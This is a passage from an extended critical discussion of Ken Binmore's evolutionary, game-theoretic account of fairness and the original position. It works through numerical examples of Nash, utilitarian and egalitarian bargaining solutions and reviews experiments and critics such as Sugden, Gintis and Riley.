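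Binmore reaches a result much like Rawls's without using the maximin rule. His parties weigh probabilities in the ordinary way, but they can't rely on each other to accept the worse role if they draw it. This limits them to the same set of deals they would face if they were as pessimistic as Rawls supposed and acted as though they were certain to get the worse role. Binmore rejects such pessimism as irrational.

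This derivation has a weak step. The threat of another toss makes the two roles equally good, but that doesn't necessarily make their gains equal. If the status quo isn't subtracted from the payoffs in the table, the roles are equally good when Adam and Eve go to location 6 four days out of five and to location 5 on the fifth. Each then gets 26.8. To get exactly location 6, Binmore has to assume that being Adam with no meeting is just as good as being Eve with no meeting, which he says "similar considerations" lead to.

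People's willingness to toss again can rule out certain deals, but it can't determine how they compare two lives in which no deal has been made. Ruth, the observer who compared Adam's and Eve's lives earlier, thought Eve with nothing was better off than Adam with nothing. In a society that agreed with her, the parties would insist on making up for Adam's worse start as well as sharing the gains. The result might be closer to Rawls than Binmore's solution, since it would give extra help to whoever began worse off.

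### Rawls's "strains of commitment"

Binmore presents his argument as an extension of an idea in *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls held that people behind the veil should not agree to anything they might later find intolerable, because they have to be able to keep their word even if the worst happens. As *The Strains of Commitment* explains, some readers consider this the key to Rawls's case against average utilitarianism, which could require some people to give up their liberty or live in poverty so that others can gain more.

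Binmore thinks Rawls should have taken these concerns to their logical extreme. If people may find it hard to honour a bargain that turns out badly for them, a theory shouldn't assume they will. Everything about the original position then has to be self-policing, including the way people use it.

This changes Rawls's idea a good deal. Rawls worried about terrible outcomes, such as agreeing to a society with slaves and then finding that you are one. At location 8 Eve is far better off than if she had stayed at home, and keeping that agreement would hardly be a strain in Rawls's sense. Binmore still excludes the agreement, because Eve would like another chance to be Adam.

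In his chapter, Binmore drops all natural duties, including Rawls's duty to comply, and admits that this is a lot to give up to vindicate a theory founded on duty.

### Who grants the re-run?

In his comment on Binmore's lecture, Sugden describes this feature of the theory as a right to demand a re-run. Binmore justifies this right by arguing that a procedure for choosing an equilibrium must be as self-policing as the equilibrium itself. He assumes that people will cheat on the procedure whenever they can, so it can survive only if nobody has a reason to cheat.

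But if Eve is free to reject the first toss, Adam is also free to refuse a second. He gets 40 at location 8 and would expect only 29 from another toss, so he has reason to refuse. A rule letting anyone reopen the bargain at any time would itself need support, and removing the enforcer doesn't provide it.

Seabright reads the theory as saying that people who do badly must have no incentive to walk away from the social contract altogether. This condition would be easier to justify, since Eve needs nobody's permission to leave, but it is also much weaker. If she walks away from location 8, she goes from 18 to 2. Her and Adam's freedom to leave rules out only locations 1 and 10. Eve could threaten to stay at home unless Adam offers her something better, and he might give way because he has more to lose. But that is ordinary hard bargaining, which by Binmore's account would take them to location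 7.

The folk theorem also allows the utilitarian outcome. If Adam and Eve meet regularly and are patient, they can keep going to location 8 indefinitely without a king to enforce it. So the absence of an enforcer isn't enough to produce the egalitarian solution. Binmore also has to assume that people treat a complaint from whoever drew the worse role as a reason to start again.

They might do so by convention. If everyone expects such a complaint to reopen the question, ignoring it could start a quarrel that is worse for both sides than giving way, so the convention could sustain itself. But a convention of ignoring such complaints could sustain itself too. For example, friends who draw lots for a spare ticket generally accept the result and have little sympathy for a loser who asks to draw again.

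Binmore's own history of fairness begins with a bargain of this second kind. The foragers who insured each other against an unlucky hunt chose the pact that was best for them on average, and they kept to it without an outside enforcer. Neither could ask to repeat the day's hunt. If the original position developed from pacts like these, we might expect people who use it to choose what is best on average too.

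There is a good reply to this, although Binmore doesn't make it in these terms. An unlucky forager can expect to be lucky another day, so over time he gains from the pact, but Eve will never take a turn at being Adam. If she accepts location 8 today because an imaginary coin fell against her, it will fall against her tomorrow and every day after that. She has much more reason to object than someone who has lost a real lottery, and others may well see her complaint as reasonable.

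This makes the right to a re-run plausible where people's roles are permanent. But that right depends on what people are willing to accept, which Binmore cannot derive from the lack of an enforcer. Sugden thinks the theory is weakest where Binmore has to show that social evolution would select such an elaborate procedure. In his published reply, Binmore defends game theorists' habit of switching between rational and evolutionary readings of an equilibrium, but he doesn't discuss the re-run.

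### Dominant leaders and benign ones

Binmore writes that fairness is nature's solution to the equilibrium selection problem "in those cases when a dominant leader is unavailable". A dominant leader can solve the problem more quickly by naming a location, and everyone goes there because they expect the others to. A leader who is Adam's friend may name location 9, where Adam gets 44 and Eve gets 8. Eve will still go, because she would get only 2 by staying away.

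The utilitarian solution fits the case where a benign leader enforces what people would agree to behind the veil. The leader must be strong enough to overrule anyone who wants to reopen the agreement, and must want only to carry it out. Binmore assumes both qualities. He doesn't show that power makes a leader benign, or that a merely powerful leader has any reason to prefer location 8 to location 9.

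Binmore applies this to modern states. If we think of a government as an omnipotent but benign power that enforces what people have decided under fair conditions, Harsanyi's analysis gives it a reason to make utilitarian decisions. The analysis fails if government officials have personal interests like everyone else, as Binmore believes they do.

Peer pressure can act as an enforcer, just as a person or government can. Binmore says that strong peer pressure would also lead to utilitarian norms, so he avoids calling recent foragers "egalitarian", although most anthropologists do.

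Binmore gets the egalitarian solution only if fairness developed in the loosely organised early bands he describes, where partners policed each other in pairs. He thinks it agrees better with modern experiments on fairness, but concedes that he would have to dismiss the agreement as a coincidence if nobody could make a case that such bands existed.

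## How the standard of comparison comes to follow bargaining power

In the Meeting Game, Adam does much better under the egalitarian solution if his social index is 2 than if it is 1, so the origin of the indices matters a great deal. Binmore thinks that people acquire them by copying one another, and that this copying gradually brings the indices into line with bargaining power.

### Three time scales

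In his chapter for Fleurbaey and colleagues, Binmore adapts the economist's distinction between the short run and the long run. In the short run, people make decisions with all their preferences fixed. In the medium run, which he calls social time, empathetic preferences can change, and the social indices change with them. Personal preferences change only in the long run, through biological evolution. Adam and Eve therefore take the indices as given when they settle a particular dispute, but the indices change over many disputes.

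Empathetic preferences change because people imitate success. Binmore treats a set of empathetic preferences and a way of bargaining as parts of a meme, Richard Dawkins's word for a habit or idea that spreads between people as a gene spreads between generations. In the model, someone with a different meme appears in a population where nearly everyone has the same one. Onlookers watch this newcomer bargain with someone who has the common meme, and they use their own standard to compare what the two get. If the newcomer does better, some onlookers adopt the newcomer's meme. They need not know what they are copying, and in Binmore's lecture they imitate people they admire or respect.

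### A standard that nobody gains by misstating

This process stops when people's preferences form what Binmore calls an empathy equilibrium. Suppose each person behind the veil could make everyone believe they had any empathetic preferences they liked. In an empathy equilibrium, nobody would gain by doing so, judged by the preferences they really have. The deception is hypothetical, but it tests whether a standard would last. If someone could gain by faking a different standard, a newcomer who sincerely held it would also do well, and others would copy it.

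The Meeting Game shows how the test works. Binmore calls the people behind the veil John and Oskar, since neither knows which of them is Adam and which is Eve. With no enforcer, they can only make deals that each finds equally good in either role. If everyone gives Adam and Eve equal indices, John and Oskar choose location 6, where Adam and Eve each gain 24.

Suppose John now claims that nine of Adam's units are worth only eight of Eve's. He would then need a gain of 27 as Adam to match a gain of 24 as Eve. But when Adam gains 27, Eve can gain at most 22, so the old deal is no longer possible and Oskar has to give way. The Nash bargaining solution for their new problem gives John 30 if he is Adam and 26⅔ if he is Eve, while Oskar gets 20 in either role. John benefits from his claim, and onlookers will see a newcomer like him doing better than his partner.

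The table also shows what happens if everyone's indices are 3 for Adam and 2 for Eve.

| Everyone's indices (Adam : Eve) | Indices John claims | John's gain as Adam | John's gain as Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 : 1 | 9 : 8 | 30 | 26⅔ |
| 3 : 2 | 3 : 2 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 : 2 | 5 : 3 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 : 2 | 5 : 4 | 25 | 20 |

Once the indices are 3 to 2, John cannot gain by misstating them, because he loses as Eve if he exaggerates Adam's index and loses as Adam if he understates it. The ratio of 3 to 2 is therefore an empathy equilibrium. The egalitarian solution then requires Adam to gain 3 units for every 2 that Eve gains, which happens at location 7, where Adam gains 30 and Eve gains 20. Location 7 is also the Nash bargaining solution.

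The match arises because, as long as people's standard differs from the rate at which Eve's units can be traded for Adam's, someone behind the veil can profit by asking for more of whichever units take less sacrifice to provide. Around location 7, Eve gives up two units for Adam to gain three. To find the resulting standard, Binmore draws a line from the status quo to the Nash bargaining solution. The line's slope, here 20/30, is Eve's index divided by Adam's.

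Binmore proved in *Just Playing* that the two solutions coincide in this way whether or not there is an enforcer. He also cites the economist Menahem Yaari's result that if any two of the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian solutions coincide, all three do. In the Meeting Game they coincide somewhat loosely, because with indices of 3 and 2 the utilitarian total is 22⅓ at every location from 3 to 8. A utilitarian would therefore accept location 7 but have no particular reason to prefer it to the others in that range.

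So in the medium run Adam and Eve get exactly what they would have got by bargaining face to face with no thought of fairness. Binmore accepts this conclusion, writing that social evolution will "leach out all moral content" from the original position given enough time.

Binmore's argument assumes that people know one another's empathetic preferences, that onlookers can tell who has done well, and that everyone belongs to one population whose members copy each other. The model doesn't allow for one-way copying. A servant who admires the master may copy the master's view of what servants deserve, but the master is unlikely to watch how servants bargain and learn from the successful ones.

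Imitation doesn't always lead to the Nash solution either. In another chapter of the same book, Skyrms simulated people who repeatedly divide ten dollars by each naming a whole-dollar claim, with both getting nothing if the claims add up to more than ten. More successful claims spread. The simulation had no veil and no empathetic preferences, yet 6,198 of 10,000 trials ended with nearly everyone claiming half, which is the Nash solution for equals. In most of the rest, the population settled into a mixture of people who claimed 6 and people who claimed 4. These mixtures are stable but wasteful, because two people who claim 6 get nothing when they meet. Skyrms's result therefore supports Binmore only partly. Imitation can lead people to the outcome that equal bargainers would reach, but it can do so without the original position, and it can also leave them with a worse outcome.

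### What fairness still does

In Binmore's theory, people use fairness in the short run, when something has changed and the indices have not yet adjusted. This gives them a reason to use fairness rather than bargain, even if fairness eventually reproduces the results of hard bargaining.

Suppose Adam and Eve have settled on location 7, with indices of 3 and 2, when a café and a park open. Meeting at the café would give Adam 40 and Eve 26, and meeting at the park would give him 36 and her 30. Both would be better off at either place than at location 7, so they should move, but they could easily quarrel over where. They go to the café without discussion because their gains there are 36 and 24, which matches the 3 to 2 ratio of their existing standard.

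Under hard bargaining they would have chosen the park, where the product of their gains is 896, compared with 864 at the café. If nothing else changes, copying will gradually move the indices to 8 and 7, and the park will come to seem fair. A utilitarian with the old indices would have preferred the park from the start, so the two kinds of fairness lead to different choices again whenever circumstances change. In the meantime, fairness affects who gets what, and here Eve gets 4 units less than she would have under hard bargaining.

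Binmore doesn't regard this as a small role for morality, since people constantly face new everyday problems of this kind. His defence is convincing for two people choosing where to meet, but it requires the standard to adjust slowly enough, over the medium run, to last through many decisions. Fairness would have no effect of its own if the indices adjusted as soon as circumstances changed, whereas if they hardly adjusted at all, the standard would reflect the bargaining power of earlier generations.

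### Power enters through the status quo

The Nash bargaining solution depends on what each party gets without an agreement. Suppose Adam makes new friends, so that an evening without Eve is worth more to him than 4. Eve's status quo stays at 2. If the couple have to pick a single location, the Nash solution changes as follows.

| Adam's status quo | Location | Payoffs (Adam, Eve) | Gains (Adam, Eve) | Adam's index if Eve's is 1 |
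|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 34, 22 | 30, 20 | 1.5 |
| 28 | 8 | 40, 18 | 12, 16 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 9 | 44, 8 | 4, 6 | 0.67 |
| 44 | none | 44, 2 | 0, 0 | – |

The ten locations are the same, and Eve wants to meet Adam as much as ever. But as Adam's status quo rises, her payoff falls from 22 to 18 and then to 8. When his status quo reaches 44, no location is better for both of them than staying apart.

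If Adam and Eve can alternate between locations, they can do slightly better in the last two rows. When Adam's status quo is 40, the Nash solution is to go to location 9 four days in five and location 8 on the fifth, for payoffs of 43.2 and 10. When it is 44, they can both still gain by mixing location 9 with some visits to location 10, although Eve would never go there every day. Their payoffs are then 44.75 and 5. When it is above 46, Adam has no reason to meet her.

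Adam's index falls as his total rises. This looks odd, since one might expect a powerful person's index to be high, but under the egalitarian solution the index governs only his gain over the status quo. When he has more to fall back on, he can push the agreement towards places where each extra unit for him costs Eve more. It costs her two thirds of a unit around location 7 and two and a half units between locations 8 and 9. His index relative to hers falls as this cost goes up. (A small improvement in his status quo may not affect it. Between 4 and 16 the index stays at 1.5, because locations 3 to 8 lie on a straight line.)

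When Adam becomes stronger, a slow-moving standard temporarily leaves Eve worse off under the egalitarian solution than hard bargaining would. Suppose Adam's status quo jumps from 4 to 28 while the indices are still 3 and 2. He is still entitled to gain 3 units for every 2 of hers, but his gains are now counted from 28. They would have to go to location 9 about five days in eight and to location 8 on the others, which gives him about 42.5 and her 11.7. Hard bargaining would have given her 18. She recovers only as his index falls.

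### Status, effort, ability and need

Binmore makes the testable prediction that, although each society has its own indices, fairness norms in every well-established society will respond in the same way to differences in need, ability, effort and social status. He compares this to languages that share a grammar but differ in vocabulary. He predicts that people will always think it fair for someone of high status to get a smaller share than someone of low status, though how much smaller will depend on the culture.

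The table shows this pattern if high status means a good status quo, like the one Adam's new friends give him. The "share" is a share of the gains, so the prediction is compatible with great inequality. At a status quo of 28, for example, Adam gains less than Eve but ends up with more than twice as much as she does.

This also makes the prediction harder to check. Binmore mentions the poor relative at an eighteenth-century dinner table, who would have been in trouble for taking a generous helping of a favourite dish. That looks like the reverse of what he predicts. He could answer that food means more to a poor relative, who may therefore gain more utility from a small helping than the host does from a large one. If so, measuring helpings can't test the prediction. A researcher would need to measure the diners' utilities and decide what each would have had without the dinner.

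The same arithmetic suggests what to expect for the other three factors. If Adam has to make a journey that reduces his payoff by 6 whenever the couple meet, the Nash solution is to alternate between locations 7 and 8. His payoff before subtracting the journey is 37, which is 3 more than he got at location 7, so Eve in effect makes up half of his loss. If he is a strong walker and the journey reduces his payoff by only 2, he gets only 1 extra. Greater ability therefore brings him a smaller reward for the same task, though it can also improve what he could get on his own, as it did for the better hunter in the early bands.

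Need can raise or lower what a person gets. Someone who must spend 6 on medicine before an agreement does him any good is in the same position as the traveller, and gets 3 more. Someone who is needy because he has nothing to fall back on gets less in total, even if the norm grants him a larger share of the gains. Many people would think the second person has at least as strong a claim to help.

### What Rawls wanted the veil to keep out

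Rawls designed the veil of ignorance so that people could not "exploit social and natural circumstances to their own advantage". The people behind it are in effect identical, and Ślepowroński points out that this would make it arbitrary to give them unequal payoffs. In Binmore's version, Adam cannot use his new friends as a threat behind the veil, because he doesn't know that he is Adam. But John and Oskar both know what Adam would get without a deal, and they weigh his gains by a standard shaped by past bargaining. The advantage that the veil was supposed to hide therefore still affects the agreement, through the status quo and the indices.

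In *The Adaptation Problem, Evolution and Normative Economics*, Qizilbash (2007) raises a related problem, based on an argument of Amartya Sen's. People at the bottom of a society often learn to live with their situation, partly to survive. Sen used this against utilitarians, who may conclude that such people need little because they have learned to want little. Qizilbash thinks it is also a problem for Binmore's account of justice because of the role empathetic preferences play in it.

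Someone who adapts to having little could end up with a smaller share. Adam and Eve are dividing ten portions of food, and get nothing if they disagree. If each portion is worth the same to both of them, the Nash solution is five each. But suppose Eve has taught herself to be content with little, so that her utility is the square root of the number of portions she gets. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of their utilities, then gives her only 3⅓, because she is easier to satisfy and so pushes less hard for more. In the medium run the indices will adjust until people regard her third of the food as fair.

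A servant's wants can shrink in far less than biological time. If they do, an unequal bargain can produce the preferences that later make it look acceptable. Binmore's three time scales don't allow for this, since he assumes that personal preferences stay fixed while the indices adjust.

Binmore would say that none of this counts against his theory as a description. When philosophers call his conclusions about power unacceptable, he replies that they are rejecting an argument because they dislike its conclusions. He is right that an unpleasant theory can be true. The objection has more force against his use of the word "justice". Widerquist (2009), in *Review of Ken Binmore, Natural Justice*, reads him as equating justice with a social contract that works. Many brutal social contracts have worked for centuries, and the people who lived under them had reason to want a word for what was wrong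 with those contracts.

### Reform with the standards people have

Binmore tells reformers who use the original position to work with the indices people already have. He argues in his lecture that nobody will consent to a reform in the name of fairness if its results look unfair by established habit, whatever anyone preaches. He thinks it can be pointless to demand a reform before a society is ready for it. His examples are abolishing slavery in the ancient world, where even Aristotle believed that some peoples were born to be slaves, and emancipating women in the time of Spinoza, who argued that women were naturally inferior.

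Binmore isn't defending slavery, and he may be right about the ancient world. But it is hard to tell in advance which societies are ready for a reform. Eighteenth-century opponents of slavery were also addressing countries that profited from it and were used to it, and they eventually won. He can say that those countries had become ready, but a reformer of the time could have found out only by trying.

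Binmore's proposal is also in tension with his own warning that moral rules can misfire when people apply them to problems for which they did not evolve. He illustrates the warning with a young jackdaw that the biologist Konrad Lorenz saw go through all the motions of a bath on a marble table, though it had never bathed. Ślepowroński objects that using fairness norms to reorganise a state could be such a misfire, since Binmore says they evolved for small matters. People may be able to extend the norms this far, but Binmore's evidence that they work smoothly comes from everyday encounters at doorways and dinner tables.

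The mathematics suggests a kind of reform that doesn't require anyone to change their standard. Suppose the indices are 3 and 2, Adam's status quo is back at 4, and something raises Eve's from 2 to 14, such as an income of her own or the right to leave. To keep their gains in a ratio of 3 to 2, they now alternate between locations 5 and 6, which gives Adam 25 and Eve 28 instead of the earlier 34 and 22. Hard bargaining would lead to the same result, so the new arrangement is also an empathy equilibrium and copying will not undo it.

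## Whether people's sense of fairness works as Binmore says

Binmore's theory predicts what people will call fair, so experiments can test at least parts of it. He himself cites as evidence the work on equity theory that psychologists began in the 1960s.

### Shares in proportion to worth

According to equity theory, people think a division is fair when each person's gain is proportional to some measure of their worth in the situation, such as how much work they did. If Adam has worked six hours and Eve four on a job that pays 100, they will think it fair for him to get 60 and her 40. Binmore cites nineteen books and articles on the theory, published between 1961 and 2001, and traces the idea back to Aristotle.

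This rule has the same form as the egalitarian solution, in which gains over the status quo are proportional to social indices. If an extra unit of money is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, a utilitarian rule would give the whole 100 to one of the two workers, because that maximises the weighted total. People who divide pay in proportion to work are not doing that, so the equity findings favour egalitarian norms over utilitarian ones.

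They are much weaker evidence for the original position. Anyone who thinks work deserves pay will divide the money 60 to 40 without imagining being someone else. To test Binmore's explanation, an experimenter would have to measure separately how people compare Adam's gains with Eve's, and then predict the division from that. Otherwise we can choose indices of 6 and 4 after seeing the result, just as we could find a pair to fit any other division. The literature is also less uniform than Binmore's summary suggests. His list includes a paper by Pritchard subtitled "A review and critique" and one by Mellers that revises Aristotle's view.

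People also care about how a division came about. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Psychology of Justice*, offer this as a friendly amendment to Binmore, who concentrates on outcomes. In their example, people care not only that the butler is dead but also who killed him, how and why. Eve may accept a share of 40 if Adam worked longer but reject it if he rigged the clock.

### Groups that learned different conventions

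In *Focal Points and Bargaining* (1993), Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues studied where a group's idea of fairness comes from. They divided 252 students at the University of Michigan into 21 groups of twelve. In each game, two anonymous partners simultaneously claimed lottery tickets. Player I could get at most 10 tickets and player II at most 5. If their claims were compatible, both got what they had claimed. Otherwise, both got nothing. Each ticket added one percentage point to a student's chance of winning $10 at the end of a set of ten games. The students changed partners after every game and played each role about half the time.

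Each group began with ten practice games against computer opponents, which the experimenters had programmed to move towards one of four conventions. The students then played forty games with one another. The table shows how far, in tickets, the typical claims of the sixteen groups in the main experiment were from the convention they had learned.

| Convention | Tickets for players I and II | Distance when real play began | Distance at the end |
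|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.1, 4.1 | 0.71 | 2.64 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.8, 3.4 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Nash | 8.4, 2.9 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Utilitarian | 9.9, 2.1 | 0.98 | 1.55 |

(The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of the most they could possibly get, which here is 68%.)

Groups that had learned the equal or the utilitarian convention soon abandoned it. The experimenters had made the game slightly uncertain, as Nash did in his model of bargaining, so that only twelve pairs of claims were exact equilibria. These pairs ranged from 6.3 and 3.6 tickets to 9.3 and 2.5 tickets. Nearly every group ended close to one of them, and by then a typical player could have gained only about a third of a penny by changing a claim.

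Afterwards the experimenters asked the students what would be fair. In the groups that had started with equal gains, the median final claim by player I ranged from 6.35 to 7.2, and the median claim students called fair ranged from 5.55 to 7.1. In the groups that had started with the Nash convention, median final claims ranged from 8 to 8.55 and median fair claims from 7.95 to 8.2. Across all 21 groups, one more ticket in the median final claim was associated with one more ticket in the median fair claim. Individuals varied much more, and a student's own last claim explained only 14% of the variation in what students called fair. When asked directly, 35% said people ought to "play fair" in such a situation, while the others thought it acceptable to use whatever bargaining power one has.

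These results fit Binmore's view that ideas of fairness gradually come to match the outcome of hard bargaining, as they do in an empathy equilibrium. But the students would have given the same answers if they had simply called normal behaviour fair. The experiment tests how a norm of sharing forms and doesn't show that anyone used the original position.

The students were in one respect behind a real veil, because they kept changing roles and could each expect, over many games, the average of the two players' tickets. That average was 6 under the utilitarian convention, 5.65 under the Nash convention and 4.1 under equal gains. Everyone would have done best if the whole group had kept to the utilitarian convention. Yet it was the hardest to teach, although Binmore and colleagues had expected students to find it particularly attractive. Player II could do better by claiming a little more, and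 nobody could identify and punish a player who did. The experiment is therefore good evidence for Binmore's claim that an arrangement has to be self-policing to last.

The computer display may have encouraged this behaviour by helping students find the claim that would have paid best against everyone's previous choices. But five further groups played without that aid and moved away from equal gains in much the same way. The starting convention also had a lasting effect, since groups that began with equal gains ended at different equilibria from those that began with the Nash convention. A later review, *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, cites the experiment as an example of such effects.

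### Choosing rules behind an artificial veil

Other researchers have asked people to choose rules before they know how the rules will affect them. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested Rawls's prediction that people in this position would agree unanimously to make the worst-off as well off as possible. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports a larger set of experiments with groups of five students in North America and Poland.

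They found that 78% of the groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Under the same basic conditions, all 14 North American groups and 9 of the 12 Polish ones did so. Only five of the 356 people whose earlier preferences Frohlich and Oppenheimer tabulate were in a group that chose Rawls's principle. Many students worried that a high minimum would discourage people from working or studying. More than half of the 61 minimum incomes analysed were between $10,000 and $14,000, but the full range was $2,000 to $24,000.

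The experimenters carried out whatever a group decided, so these groups had an external enforcer. Binmore expects a utilitarian agreement in that case. A guaranteed minimum can be consistent with this, because a utilitarian adds up utility, not dollars. Suppose that under the first of two rules, half the people get $4,000 and half get $36,000, while under the second, half get $9,000 and half get $30,000. The first rule gives the higher average income. But if utility is the square root of income in thousands, average utility is 4 under the first rule and about 4.24 under the second, so Harsanyi's chooser would also want the higher minimum.

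Heufer, Shachat and Xu, in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, propose separating caution from a taste for equality by having people choose both among investments and among wealth distributions with the same possible payoffs. The investment choice depends only on a person's attitude to risk, so any difference between the two choices reflects a concern with how wealth is distributed.

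Other veil experiments have had mixed results. *Decisions behind the veil* reports wide support for utilitarianism and for fair equality of opportunity, with utilitarianism taking priority. Michelbach reports that people weigh several principles at once, though a considerable minority give priority to the worst-off.

All these experiments test what people choose when somebody puts them behind a veil of ignorance, so they don't directly test Binmore's claim that people act as if they had been behind one without being asked. The wide range of minimum incomes is also awkward for his theory, because people can use the original position to coordinate only if it leads them to roughly the same answer.

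An experiment by the economist Michael Kurschilgen raises the same difficulty more sharply. Some participants had to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance before making their choices. According to UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*, this made them less selfish but also drove their judgements of fairness further apart, because they already had different ideals. Seeing what their peers chose did not bring their judgements back together. Binmore could answer that people need a shared standard of comparison before they can use the original position, and that they learn it by living together. That defence is reasonable, but he would be conceding that reasoning behind a veil does little by itself to produce agreement.

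Some experimenters have also removed the enforcer. Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi (2015), in *The social contract in the laboratory*, found that people were likely to follow a rule that went against their own interests if they had helped agree on it behind a veil of ignorance. *Conformity preferences and the Rawlsian sense of justice* adds that people complied more when they played with the group that had made the agreement, and that those who complied expected others to comply too.

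This is some evidence for Rawls's view that a sense of justice makes people keep fair agreements, which Binmore regards as wishful thinking. But the experiments were short, and Binmore would expect compliance to fade if people found that they gained by breaking the rule. Marcon, Francés-Gómez and Faillo (2020), in *Distributive Justice in the Lab*, also conclude that people follow fair rules because they have actually agreed to them. If so, a merely imagined agreement may motivate them much less, and in Binmore's theory all agreements behind the veil are imaginary.

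*Conformity preferences* describes another experiment, by Degli Antoni and colleagues in 2022, in which people started with unequal endowments. Those who discussed a rule behind a veil of ignorance tended to choose one that cancelled out the arbitrary inequalities. On this point they behaved more like the people in Rawls's original position than those in Binmore's, who accept the status quo and measure gains from there.

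### Do people care about fairness, or only until they learn?

Gintis thinks Binmore is wrong about human motives. In his view, people evolved emotions that lead them to reward cooperation and punish unfairness, even when this leaves them worse off and they will never meet the culprit again. He calls this strong reciprocity. He also doesn't believe that moral rules are solutions to bargaining problems.

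Binmore answers that most such behaviour fades with experience. He expects people to find a Nash equilibrium in money only if the game is simple, the pay is adequate and they have time to learn. Somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In public goods games, which extend the same problem to larger groups, each player does best by contributing nothing to a fund that benefits everyone. Two independent surveys of these games found that about 90% of players end up contributing nothing, usually within ten rounds.

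Binmore attributes the early generosity to habits from ordinary life, where people deal with each other repeatedly. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger explained a public goods game to her research assistants among the Orma in East Africa, they at once called it the "harambee" game, after village collections for things like schools. Villagers punish people who don't contribute to a harambee. Players contributed generously in the experiment even though it had no punishment.

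However, the fall in contributions has another explanation, which fits Gintis's view. People who like to return good for good will stop contributing when they see that others are not doing their share. Binmore himself quotes a head of the American tax service on why more people had come to approve of cheating on taxes: those who comply see others getting away with it and begin to "feel like chumps". This sounds more like resentment than like learning to maximise income.

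Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found that punishment can reverse the decline. Without it, their subjects stopped contributing, as usual. When subjects could pay a small amount to make a free rider lose a larger one, they learned to cooperate over about ten rounds. This increase in cooperation is hard to explain if people simply become less kind as they play.

Binmore replies with a model by Jakub Steiner in which players are only slightly angry with free riders and punish only the worst one. Many punishers share the burden, so each bears very little of it. The punishment still keeps everyone contributing, because a lone free rider would be the worst one and so would be punished. The model shows that a little anger can have a large effect, but by using it Binmore also concedes the kind of motive Gintis was arguing for.

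The ultimatum game is harder to interpret. Adam proposes a division of $10, and if Eve refuses it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept $1, but people often refuse small offers, and this changes little over ten or so rounds. Binmore points out that any division can be an equilibrium. If Eve will refuse anything below $4, Adam does best to offer $4, and she does best to accept. He then has no reason to offer less, so her readiness to refuse costs her almost nothing, and experience gives her little reason to drop it. Binmore is right, but this means that stable behaviour in the game cannot show whether she is proud, angry or following a habit.

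In a laboratory job market that Fehr and Gächter ran with Georg Kirchsteiger, workers repaid generous employers with extra effort. Binmore looked at the final rounds, when workers had nothing more to gain from a good reputation. In 16 of the 26 cases where a worker could have repaid the employer, the worker made the least possible effort. This suggests that much of the workers' earlier extra effort was strategic, though the other ten cases suggest that some was not.

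More recent work supports part of Binmore's account. *Principles and Norms* (2022) asked each person separately what they preferred and what they thought the social norm was, then had them play a simple game of dividing money. The norms explained their choices better than the preferences did, and people who were unsure of their preferences were more likely to follow the norm. This fits Binmore's view that people bring habits into the laboratory instead of maximising a fixed taste for fairness. The study doesn't show that the habits fade, or that they came from bargaining behind a veil.

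The philosopher Jonathan Riley goes further than Gintis and argues that culture can reshape people's motives. He accepts that Binmore's argument is very strong if people are mainly self-interested. But he thinks human nature is flexible enough that people can come to see themselves as no different from anyone else where vital interests are at stake. Their consciences would then enforce a utilitarian arrangement by making them feel intensely guilty if they cheated.

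In Binmore's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 3 instead of 2. If guilt lowers that 3 to 1.5, both playing dove becomes an equilibrium even if Adam and Eve never meet again. Both playing hawk is still an equilibrium if nobody feels guilty about refusing to cooperate with a cheat. Guilt changes the payoffs, so this doesn't refute Binmore's mathematics. But in his theory an enforcer leads to a utilitarian bargain, and Riley in effect places the enforcer inside each person. The public goods experiments suggest that most people's consciences are too weak to play that role when they deal with strangers for small sums. The experiments are weaker evidence about what a determined upbringing could achieve.

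### Conventions without a veil

In Sugden's example, drivers let whoever reaches a crossroads first go first. They need no unusual motives or veil of ignorance to do this, and when there are queues on both roads, they end up taking turns.

Their rule can give a different answer from a bargain behind the veil when people's needs differ. Suppose Adam reaches the crossroads first on his way to buy a newspaper, and he can see that Eve has a sick child in her car. Sugden's rule lets Adam go first. If Adam imagined that he might be either driver, he would wave Eve through. Many people would do so, which suggests that they care about more than who arrived first, but ordinary sympathy would explain this as well as a bargain behind the veil does. Drivers rarely know each other's errands, though, so they need a rule that doesn't depend on knowing them.

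Equal division can also spread by imitation, as it did in most of Skyrms's simulations in the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues. The other simulations usually ended with a mixture of two thirds modest people, who claim 4 of the ten dollars, and one third greedy people, who claim 6. The modest always get 4. The greedy get 6 two thirds of the time, so they also average 4. A newcomer who claims 5 gets it only when paired with a modest person, and so averages 3.33.

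The newcomer does better if people tend to meet others with the same habit. Suppose everyone meets such a person one time in five and otherwise meets people at random. The mixture adjusts so that the greedy and the modest still average 4, but the newcomer, who claims 5, now averages 4.33. Equal division can therefore spread, although nobody has compared being one person with being another. In models by the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf, equal division can also become established among people who learn from experience what their partners will claim.

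The people in these models are in identical positions, so an equal split is an obvious outcome. Binmore's theory relies on fairness mainly where positions differ. But the students in Michigan had unequal opportunities in each game and settled on unequal claims, again with no sign that they reasoned from behind a veil of ignorance. Conventions seem able to explain both cases.

Conventions explain less about how people deal with new situations. Binmore thinks people divide new gains in the ratio they are used to, while Sugden thinks they extend an old rule by analogy. An experimenter could compare these ideas by changing the possible claims after the fortieth game. On Binmore's account, students who had settled on 8.4 and 2.9 tickets should keep roughly the same ratio between their gains. Students following a simpler habit might keep claiming 8.4 for as long as they could.

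### Does a small-group norm scale up?

Ślepowroński doubts that norms which evolved for small matters can reorganise a state, even if Binmore is right about how they work. Binmore himself wrote in *Playing Fair* that it is "highly misleading to generalize" from close-knit groups to society as a whole.

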